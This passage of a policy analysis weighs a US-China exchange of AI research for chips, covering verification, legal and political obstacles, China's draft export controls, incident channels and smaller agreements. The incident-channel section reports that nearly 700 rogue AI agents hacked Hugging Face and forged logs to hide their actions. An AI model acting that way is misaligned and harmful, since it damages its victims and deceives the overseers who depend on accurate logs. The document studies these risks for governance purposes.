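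Forethought's alternative is to stop building data centres and let software improve slowly. If this went badly, governments could allow more building later, which would be much easier than destroying existing data centres. Kokotajlo calls the idea reasonable but prefers his own version, partly because extra compute would make it practical to use safer, less efficient models. For an exchange of research and chips, a softer version of his codes might be enough. If chips needed a new code every month, either government could suspend the other's computing for a few weeks and then restore it, which is a more believable threat than wrecking the economy.

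### Why countries would keep the deal

Friedman's main objection would apply even if all the monitoring worked. Inspectors can show that a country has broken a rule, but they can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. Each side would also still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes.

Past agreements partly support him. The US left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Astral Codex Ten notes that the last one was suspended in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine and expired in 2026.

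The best reply is that a country only needs to expect more from staying this year than from leaving, and doesn't need a permanent reason to comply. Verification helps by letting the other side respond quickly to cheating, and small steps help by limiting what either side can gain from one betrayal. Plan A estimates a 48 percent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, or about 6 percent a year if the risk is constant. The resulting 94 percent chance of surviving each year is well above the 50 percent that China needed and the 80 percent that the US needed in the yearly exchange.

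That reply holds only if the reward for leaving stays small. If the deal has a 94 percent chance of surviving each year, its future is worth about 1.5 points to the US and 4.4 to China. An American president who believed that American companies could safely build superintelligence in two weeks would value that far above 1.5 points, and might leave openly even under full inspection. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest against the later years of Plan A, when compute and forbidden methods have accumulated. It has less force against a deal that limits the growth of compute and lets the two governments renegotiate their shares every year or two, before either would gain much by leaving.

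## Getting consent from companies, Congress and the Chinese leadership

A deal that both governments would keep could still be blocked before it starts. An American president can license chip exports almost alone, but a law requiring companies to open their research would have to pass Congress and survive court challenges. The Chinese leadership faces fewer domestic obstacles. It would still have to let foreigners into China's data centres and accept a deal that the Chinese press might call an American trick to stay ahead.

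### What American companies would lose

Unpublished research is one reason investors value the leading labs so highly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at about $1.4 trillion. Customers, staff and access to chips presumably account for most of that value. But if unpublished research accounts for even 1 percent, publishing it all would cost the two companies' shareholders about $34 billion at those valuations.

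China would probably gain less than that. If full disclosure multiplied its effective compute by 1.2 to 1.4, as estimated earlier, the research would be worth 340,000 to 680,000 H100 equivalents to China, or $7 billion to $14 billion at an assumed $20,000 each. The exchange could still be worthwhile, because much of what shareholders lost would go to other companies and their customers. But Washington couldn't expect China's side of the bargain to cover the companies' losses.

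Those losses would also be uneven. The lab with the best methods would give away more than it received, while one that had fallen behind would get its rivals' methods for nothing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI developers that they may soon have to slow down, but that no lab can risk doing so alone. A publication rule for every lab would remove the fear of acting alone, but the leading lab would still lose more than it gained. The companies with the most money to fight the rule would therefore probably oppose it most strongly.

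Chip makers' interests depend on what form the compute concession takes. Nvidia would welcome permission to sell chips to China, or to data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Nvidia would have much less reason to welcome a cap on compute or a promise to build data centres more slowly, because far more of the world's AI chips go to the US than to China.

Labs might accept some openness in return for predictable rules from the government, because they can lose their best products for weeks without much warning. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks this year to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

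### Could the law force them to publish?

The American government has more power to collect companies' secrets than to publish them. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to order AI developers to report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The act protects confidential information companies provide under it, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence. A separate statute makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. The government would almost certainly need a new law to publish frontier research month after month.

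The government might also owe compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given regulators test data on its pesticides. The court held that disclosing data submitted while the law promised confidentiality could be a taking. Data that Monsanto submitted after Congress changed the law had no such protection, because the company knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell its products.

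Congress could copy that structure. From a set date, a company would need a licence to train models above a certain size, and would have to publish its methods as a condition of the licence. The government would pay for any earlier research it wanted to open. This is a drawback if the exchange begins with older methods, because companies developed those expecting to keep them secret. But they should also be the cheapest to buy, since competitors already know most of them.

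Later cases make the licensing route less certain. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes and given the tobacco companies nothing in return except permission to keep selling. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could demand property, and contrasted it with selling dangerous pesticides. A judge might therefore have to decide whether training a frontier model is more like selling raisins or selling pesticides. The government would have a good argument that it is more like selling pesticides, because Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

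### The employees' letter

Many of the people who know the secrets want the world to be able to slow down. Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence; and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

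This is the petition that encouraged Kokotajlo, but it asks only for preparation. Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it doesn't call for changing the present pace. OpenAI's response, which Zvi reproduces, was also conditional. OpenAI wrote that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

IFP, an American think tank, breaks the letter's case into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good response. IFP finds some empirical support for the first claim and says the other two rest more on qualitative arguments. It also thinks "pacing" is too vague to be a policy. It would set a threshold in advance by defining dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed it, the government would encourage the company to move chips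 and staff into serving customers or making AI safer.

IFP recommends working with China on guidelines for managing rapid progress and on preparing for verification, but it also wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines and a stronger defence against distillation. A policymaker can therefore take the letter seriously and still oppose both halves of the exchange. Signing the letter also doesn't mean that employees would accept publication, since many of them presumably own shares whose value depends partly on secrecy.

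### What company leaders promised

The employees' bosses became much more outspoken in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian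 ones. Anthropic could not carry out the second or third step alone, so it made no firm commitment to them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). He also said the labs didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety. He expects progress to stay rapid, though slower than it could be.

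Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Harder ones would require tests before release, or limit how fast AI systems can build better versions of themselves. A general slowdown or pause would be hardest. He compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side with a deterrent. None of these agreements would require either country to publish its research.

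On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026) lists the accord's terms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

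Anthropic announced specific terms for its own slowdown on 30 November. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, far longer than Anthropic's voluntary 14.

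Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström optimistically supposes that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so the waits would total 84 days. Amodei's legal version would add 12 to 18 months, much closer to the year or two that he says could greatly reduce the risk.

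Investors didn't seem to mind the plan. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the plan gave away no secrets.

The embedded evaluators bring the companies closer to filtered transparency, but Amodei has in mind evaluators from independent groups such as METR, and the Chinese government would have no part in choosing them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei supports coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and in his first essay he promises extra time for safety without giving up America's lead. He also hopes that rivals will adopt safety techniques once a company publishes them, so the labs would probably give up safety research more willingly than any other part of the exchange.

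Other objections come from outside the big labs. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, opposes letting a few companies set the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. Publishing research would partly address his objection, because Cohere could then read what the leading labs were doing. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution says that audits will remain under company control until the companies make their commitments firm and public. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in September, the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

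### The president, Congress and voters

The White House has much more freedom to act on chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over sensitive exports, and the Commerce Department issues the licences. Trump did not need a vote in Congress to permit H200 sales. A deal in which America allows chip exports and China opens its labs therefore faces fewer legal obstacles in Washington than one in which America opens its own research.

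Congress has tried to reduce that freedom. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips much as it can block arms exports. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers offer their products to American customers before Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of the defence bill in December 2025. These bills and the House's lopsided vote on rented compute suggest that a president who offered China a lot more computing power would meet opposition in both parties.

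Opposition in Congress might not stop a determined president. The president could veto a resolution to block a sale, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses. The president could also make an executive agreement with China instead of a treaty, which would need two-thirds of the Senate. But a later president could cancel such an agreement just as easily. American chip policy has already reversed several times, so China would value a deal more if Congress wrote it into law, though such a deal would be harder to get.

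The president is also an obstacle for now. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). He wrote that the only guardrail America needs is a strong and smart president, and told an audience by phone that Amodei's words "won't stop our progress". His administration is also secretive about its AI policy. On 9 September, advocates had to ask Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

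The security agencies would probably object to both halves of the exchange. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned companies about Chinese distillation, so they are unlikely to favour giving Chinese labs the methods as well. They would also worry about what Chinese inspectors might see in American data centres. Military and intelligence work could move to separate sites, but Beijing would then want to know how many chips were there. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor a foreign country's compute without that country's help. This might make inspections more acceptable to the agencies, because they could check China's declarations against their own evidence.

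Public opinion is more favourable to slowing AI than to trading with China. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that AI is polling "mostly underwater", meaning that more people dislike it than like it, and that many communities are fighting new data centres. A voter who doesn't want a data centre nearby might like a cap on compute but hate the idea of sending chips or research to China. General polls about AI can't settle this, so a useful poll would describe the whole package, including Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

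This is one reason to start with domestic regulation, as Kokotajlo now recommends. He told Lawfare that China hawks will want Beijing to commit first, but that many Americans want regulation whatever China does. Domestic licensing would also provide the legal basis for publishing new research later.

### What Beijing wants

Specialists on China doubt that its leaders see AI mainly as a race to superintelligence. Kyle Chan, who made this point to Congress in April, told Brookings in June that China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", and compared its plans for AI with its earlier adoption of computers and the internet. Edelman, who also dislikes the word "race", partly disagrees. He thinks the idea is more deeply rooted in Chinese politics than in American politics, and that Americans often use it to justify policies they have already chosen.

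If Chan is right, the US could make the mistake of offering methods that help only on the largest clusters, when Beijing might be more interested in methods for running good models cheaply. Those methods would also be less dangerous to share, although anything that makes models cheaper to run also frees chips for research. Chips would still be useful to China, since Chan thinks the controls are slowing Chinese labs in the near term. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases show only that it won't accept foreign chips at the expense of its own chip industry.

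Chinese officials talk about AI risk but reject the American version of the slowdown. In September the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. In October a commerce ministry spokesperson said China wanted to work with other countries, on the basis of mutual respect and equal benefit, against the proliferation of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. Xie and Huang (2026), writing for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, also quote the spokesperson on the need to keep AI under human control at all times. Together with the warning in *Qiushi*, these statements suggest that some officials take the danger seriously and object mainly to who would set the terms.

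Chinese readers' suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei does want to slow AI and keep America ahead. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that China doesn't need American permission to speed up or slow down. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's letter an attempt to hang on to a vanishing lead. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation by the state newspaper Global Times, reaches the same conclusion and notes that the companies calling for restraint were still adding computing power and preparing new models.

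If China agreed to a ratio of compute, it would seem to be formally accepting second place. Washington could make the ratio easier to agree to by wording it as a guaranteed minimum share for China that rises on fixed dates. Xi seems open to talking. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA, says Xi wants a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety". But Triolo thinks the two countries still lack basic agreement on the role of government and on which models to test. Their September summit settled only much smaller matters.

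### China's draft controls on AI technology

China has also begun to treat its own AI research as something to withhold. Trivium China, a research firm, discussed reports in July that the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls, which could change how Chinese labs release model weights. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of exports that are banned or require a licence.

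MOFCOM's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), would add 40 technologies to China's export controls, banning 14 from export and restricting 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI (large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing) and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The banned AI technologies include tools that generate and mutate malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they also include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Exporting AI tools that help find software flaws would require a licence.

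The treatment of each technology depends on how it leaves the country, as the ministry explained to Xie and Huang.

| How restricted AI technology reaches foreigners | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| It is already public, through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Foreign customers use a model through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
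| A company releases it as open source, or uses it in joint research abroad | Automatic licence, with little delay |
| A company installs a model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| A company installs a model locally abroad in other ways | Ordinary licence |

The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they sell a listed technology to a foreign buyer, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) also reports.

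The exemption for published work helps total research transparency. Once a Chinese method is public, anyone may use it, and American export rules also generally exclude published information. But the Chinese exemption covers only technology already in the public domain. A company that wants to publish a restricted method for the first time would go through the automatic licence, so the government would have a record of each release and could later make approval harder. The ministry could not approve a banned technology this way, so Beijing would have to change its list before it could promise to publish everything.

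Filtered transparency fits the rules less well. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. An American auditor who studied a restricted training method in Shanghai and then flew home might break the rules even if the method was never published. The two governments would need to agree on an explicit exception for inspectors in the Chinese rules, and perhaps in the American ones too, because US law can treat sharing unpublished technology with a foreigner as an export.

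The list also suggests what Beijing would least like inspectors to see. If it won't let companies export agents built for defence and core government work, it is unlikely to show them to Americans. Negotiators could exempt such systems from research inspections and still count the chips they run on. But either country could then hide a secret project by labelling it government work, so the two sides would need to limit how much compute each could exempt.

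The draft gives China something new to trade. Until now, its best developers have published so much that Washington had little reason to offer anything in return. If releases become less automatic, Beijing could offer continued access in exchange for chips, as it did with rare-earth magnets in 2025.

### Allies and third countries

America's allies would have to deliver much of what Washington promised. The US can often block foreign companies from selling chips or chip-making machines to China, because those products depend on American technology, but it can't order those companies to sell. A promise of memory chips for Huawei would therefore depend on South Korean companies, and a promise of advanced chip-making machines would depend on the Dutch.

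These firms would gain Chinese customers if Washington relaxed the controls, but a cap on the world's compute could cost them more in sales elsewhere. Their governments would also want to know whether the controls would stay relaxed, because a company that built a factory for Chinese orders could lose its investment if the next president changed the rules.

Taiwan has the most to fear, because Plan A's auditors would have to work inside TSMC's factories there. Beijing claims the island as its territory, so Chinese officials could hardly work there as neutral inspectors. Taipei might accept monitors from a third country instead. It would also worry that Washington would be less willing to defend Taiwan's factories if a deal made them less important to the US.

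European governments are uneasy about depending on either side. At this year's Munich Security Conference, Edelman heard Europeans worry that Washington could cut off the American models their companies relied on, and that Chinese technology was a security risk. Published research would help with both worries, because European labs could build their own models and inspect the methods behind foreign ones. But Europeans would still need chips, and would have reason to resent a treaty that let the US and China decide how many they could have.

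Other countries would get the research without promising anything in return. By Epoch AI's figures, they hold about 18 percent of the world's AI compute, nearly twice China's share. If full disclosure helped labs there as much as it would help Chinese ones, the effect would be like raising that share to between 22 and 25 percent. Much of this compute belongs to American companies, and no single government controls it, so the military risk is smaller than one would expect from the total. But some of it is in countries that neither Washington nor Beijing fully trusts.

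China would probably welcome some of this spread. The commerce ministry says it supports AI development in the global South, and promises extra help with technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Open research would let Beijing present the bargain as benefiting poorer countries as well as the two great powers.

Any country can read published research, but the exchange can make future chips conditional on inspections. That gives most governments a good reason to join, since almost none can make advanced chips themselves. That incentive is weakest for a country that already has a large data centre, because it could read the papers, keep its chips and refuse inspections.

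## Smaller agreements if the full exchange fails

No public account of the talks between Washington and Beijing mentions an offer to trade research for chips. But the two governments have made several much smaller agreements, and could make others without settling how much compute each country gets.

### What they have agreed so far

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military uses of AI. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the conversation drifted into politics and trade because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each already wanted this for his own reasons, so neither was making a concession.

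Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the Geneva talks were the last official US-China dialogue on AI for more than two years. MacCarthy and Schonander think the turning point came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing the next month to resume talks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but China's foreign ministry confirmed only an "intergovernmental dialogue".

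After meeting the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, Bessent described an emergency hotline and talks on protocols for rogue AI agents and non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade and has one sentence on the AI talks.

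After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the US and Chinese governments both announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese accounts still call it "artificial intelligence". Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the American fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

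The two accounts differ most over the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for the countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention military AI, and it presents the point as Xi's view, not as an agreement.

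The omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, because these summaries are short. But the US would find it hard to hold China to a promise that appears only in the American account. The promise is also vague. A human could be "involved" by choosing every target or by approving a whole campaign once.

The next round of the dialogue was due in November, and it is unclear whether it took place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Two weeks later Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the next round as set for November. Neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting since then, though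 officials may have treated the summit as the next round.

### Were research and chips on the table?

Opening research was apparently not on the agenda. According to Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, before the September talks the US wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks, ask labs in both countries to "police themselves", and complain about Chinese distillation. The Chinese worried that the US didn't regulate its most advanced models enough. The closest either side came to research openness was the exchange of testing methods.

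Chips were part of the wider relationship but apparently not of the AI talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* says both countries de-escalated in the six months before the May summit, with the US relaxing controls on the H200 chip and China suspending controls on rare earths. The summit created a Board of Trade, but according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the board seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out advanced chips, AI and export controls.

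In November the US moved in the opposite direction when the Commerce Department announced its new limits on rented compute, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, because Trump had taken a "very firm line".

### Warning each other about incidents

The incident channel is the most useful thing the two governments have agreed on, if they make it work. Chen reports that in July nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide what they had done. If a similar swarm attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think the American government had ordered it. A quick and credible warning through the channel could prevent retaliation.

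Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest copying the forum where the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. American and Chinese officials would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for warnings and review incidents together. Godek and Elmgren think such forums last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime forum is only a partly encouraging precedent, because China cancelled its meetings in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. An AI channel would be of little use in emergencies if either side closed it whenever relations were bad.

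logogram, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recommends keeping the channel voluntary and using it regularly, so that it works in a crisis. It would cover accidents, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors, while other channels handled attacks clearly attributed to a state. That division makes sense on paper, but the victim of an attack often doesn't know at first who is behind it. The country whose agents have escaped would therefore have to call before anyone had established the facts, and might be reluctant to admit fault.

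Berkowitz (2026) observes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has said which incidents require a call or what the caller must disclose. A government could also order an attack and blame rogue agents. A joint review might expose the lie, but only if investigators could see the lab's logs, which would mean opening some research after all. A hotline also would not slow the race that makes accidents more likely.

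### Sharing only safety research

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts. It would start with a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests for these dangers and reduces them, including how it contains models and makes them follow their users' intentions.

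They stress that this would not be a negotiation. Neither government would adopt a test because the other had promised to, and neither would owe anything for what it learned. They borrow the word "parallel" for this approach from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

The exchange could help even if the two countries distrusted each other completely. A Chinese lab that learns how to stop its agents escaping makes Americans safer, and the reverse is true. The exchange could be particularly useful for open-weight models, because nobody knows how to stop users from removing the models' safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander favor discussing that problem but not pressing China to stop releasing such models, since Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies.

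Safety research is hard to separate from other research, however. A method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product. A would-be attacker can learn what to look for from a detailed test for dangerous biological knowledge. The experts could share results and general procedures first, and leave training methods and the most sensitive test questions for later.

Even perfect sharing wouldn't give a company with a close rival time to use what it learned. Bostrom's worry about close races therefore applies to this agreement too, though the agreement narrows the gap between competitors far less than publishing everything would.

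According to former American officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), the talks could also give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Americans to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible. If both sides sent people mainly to listen, neither would learn much.

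### Joint guidelines and verification trials

IFP would use the dialogue to prepare for a faster and more dangerous period without committing either country to slow down now. American and Chinese officials would draw up compatible guidelines for companies that automate AI research. Companies from both countries set a modest precedent when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

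The officials would also discuss which verification tools each country might accept, and whether inspectors should come from the other country or a third party. IFP wants most of the work on these tools to happen in the United States. A consortium of American government and industry would build prototypes, test them on dedicated hardware, run prize competitions and eventually construct a data centre that outsiders could fully verify.

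Technology that lets a data centre prove what it is running would be worth developing even if the dialogue failed, because it would also be useful for agreements between American companies, or between the US and its allies. The obvious next step would be to test the same monitoring equipment on a small cluster in the US and another in China. The clusters could run open-weight models on older chips, so that neither side risked its secrets. Engineers would then be allowed to try to cheat the monitoring, to find weaknesses before a government could exploit them.

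Neither government can learn from trials whether the other will admit inspectors to its best laboratories. Guidelines have a similar weakness, because a company can sign them and then ignore them when following them becomes expensive. But if a frightening incident suddenly made both governments willing to accept limits, they would lose less time to technical work because some of it would already be done.

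IFP combines this with a plan to extend the American lead, which it puts at about eight months. It estimates that tighter controls could raise America's compute advantage from about 10:1 to well over 100:1, adding several months to the lead. It also cites an estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months, though this comes from the industry, which has an interest in a high figure. If these figures are right, defending against distillation would help about as much as a tenfold increase in the compute advantage. It would also probably antagonise Beijing and America's allies less.

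### American rules first

Kokotajlo later took the view that domestic regulation should probably come before a deal with China. This suggests a different kind of small agreement, in which the US would regulate its own labs and invite China to adopt similar rules. Neither country would have to reveal its methods to the other, and American officials could start without waiting for China.

An American law that already restricted American companies might answer some Chinese concerns, including the worry about weak American regulation. Another concern is equal treatment. Chen reports that a blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that limits on frontier AI apply equally to both countries' models. Such a law would be better evidence of good faith than a speech about pacing.

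The risk is that China wouldn't match the rules. Suppose the law made labs wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research, as Amodei has proposed, and each day of waiting set American labs back a day. If Chinese labs never slowed down, an eight-month lead would last about four generations of models with a 60-day wait, or fewer than three with a 90-day wait. In practice the lead would probably last longer, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and would have less to copy.

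Congress could limit this risk by making the wait lapse after two generations unless China had adopted something comparable. The US would then lose at most four to six months of its lead, and Beijing would have a deadline. But if China wanted to catch up, it might prefer to let the deadline pass and benefit from both delays without reciprocating. Rules worth having anyway, such as security standards and incident reports, should therefore not depend on a Chinese response.

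Both governments have recently been moving away from AI regulation. In early September they signed the Carolina Principles, a G20 agreement that discourages rules made specifically for AI. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. For now, the first part of the plan may be harder than the second.

### Halting large training runs

The most drastic alternative is a draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in November 2025, which the US and China would lead. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored facility. People could keep using existing models that inspectors considered safe.

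These limits are strict. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, which is nearly two years old, took about four times as much compute as the limit allows. The limit on unmonitored chips is low because many small clusters could otherwise replace a large one. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

Neither country would have to share its methods, which would avoid much of the difficulty of a research exchange. The leading companies would lose future products but keep their secrets.

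But the draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, then in a little over two years a run of 10^24 operations will achieve as much as one of 10^25 does today. IFP thinks efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year, which would shorten that to a year or less. Research is far harder to police than a data centre because researchers can develop ideas without a computer.

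A halt would also leave the two countries unequal. American models would still be better, and the US would have seven to ten times as much compute to serve customers, depending on the estimate. Beijing might prefer this to losing the race, or might see it as permanent second place. The inequality would be a minor problem to anyone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but a government that puts that risk at a few percent is unlikely to give up several years of better models to avoid it.

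### Should the talks include export controls?

MacCarthy and Schonander think export controls should stay out of the AI dialogue. Both countries can gain from better tests and fewer accidents, so neither needs a concession to take part. If chips were on the agenda, every technical question would become part of a larger bargain. Members of Congress who want tighter controls would also have a reason to oppose talks they might otherwise accept. MacCarthy and Schonander specifically reject letting China buy better chips in return for restricting its open-weight models.

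Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants the largest possible lead over China, also wants to keep chips out of the talks. But he is more ambitious about the rest of the agenda and would seek agreements that place some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities.

The argument for including chips is strongest for that combination. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial from the week before the Shenzhen summit, accuses Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports. The editorial doesn't demand anything in return for cooperation, but a Chinese negotiator easily could. Inspections and limits on research would be concessions by China, and if Washington refuses to discuss chips or open its own research, it has little to offer that Beijing wants.

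A smaller agreement could still benefit China. If the US accepted the same limits, the agreement would keep China from falling further behind, which may matter a lot to a country that is already losing. The US could also offer lower tariffs. But China would have to believe that the US would keep to the limits, and recent reversals in US chip policy make that harder.

The record so far supports MacCarthy and Schonander on small agreements. The two governments agreed on an incident channel without settling anything about chips, and met in Shenzhen even though the US had just tightened its controls. But none of these agreements requires either country to stop doing anything it wants to do, so they are poor evidence that a research cap or an inspection system could succeed on the same terms.

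The US and China should probably keep chips out of the technical experts' talks and negotiate them separately, where each side can ask for something in return for a concession. MacCarthy and Schonander would allow a separate dialogue on export controls. That dialogue wouldn't require new negotiators, because Bessent and He already discuss trade and AI at the same meetings.

### Steps that help and steps that use up leverage

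| Step | How it could help a later exchange | Leverage the US would use up |
|---|---|---|
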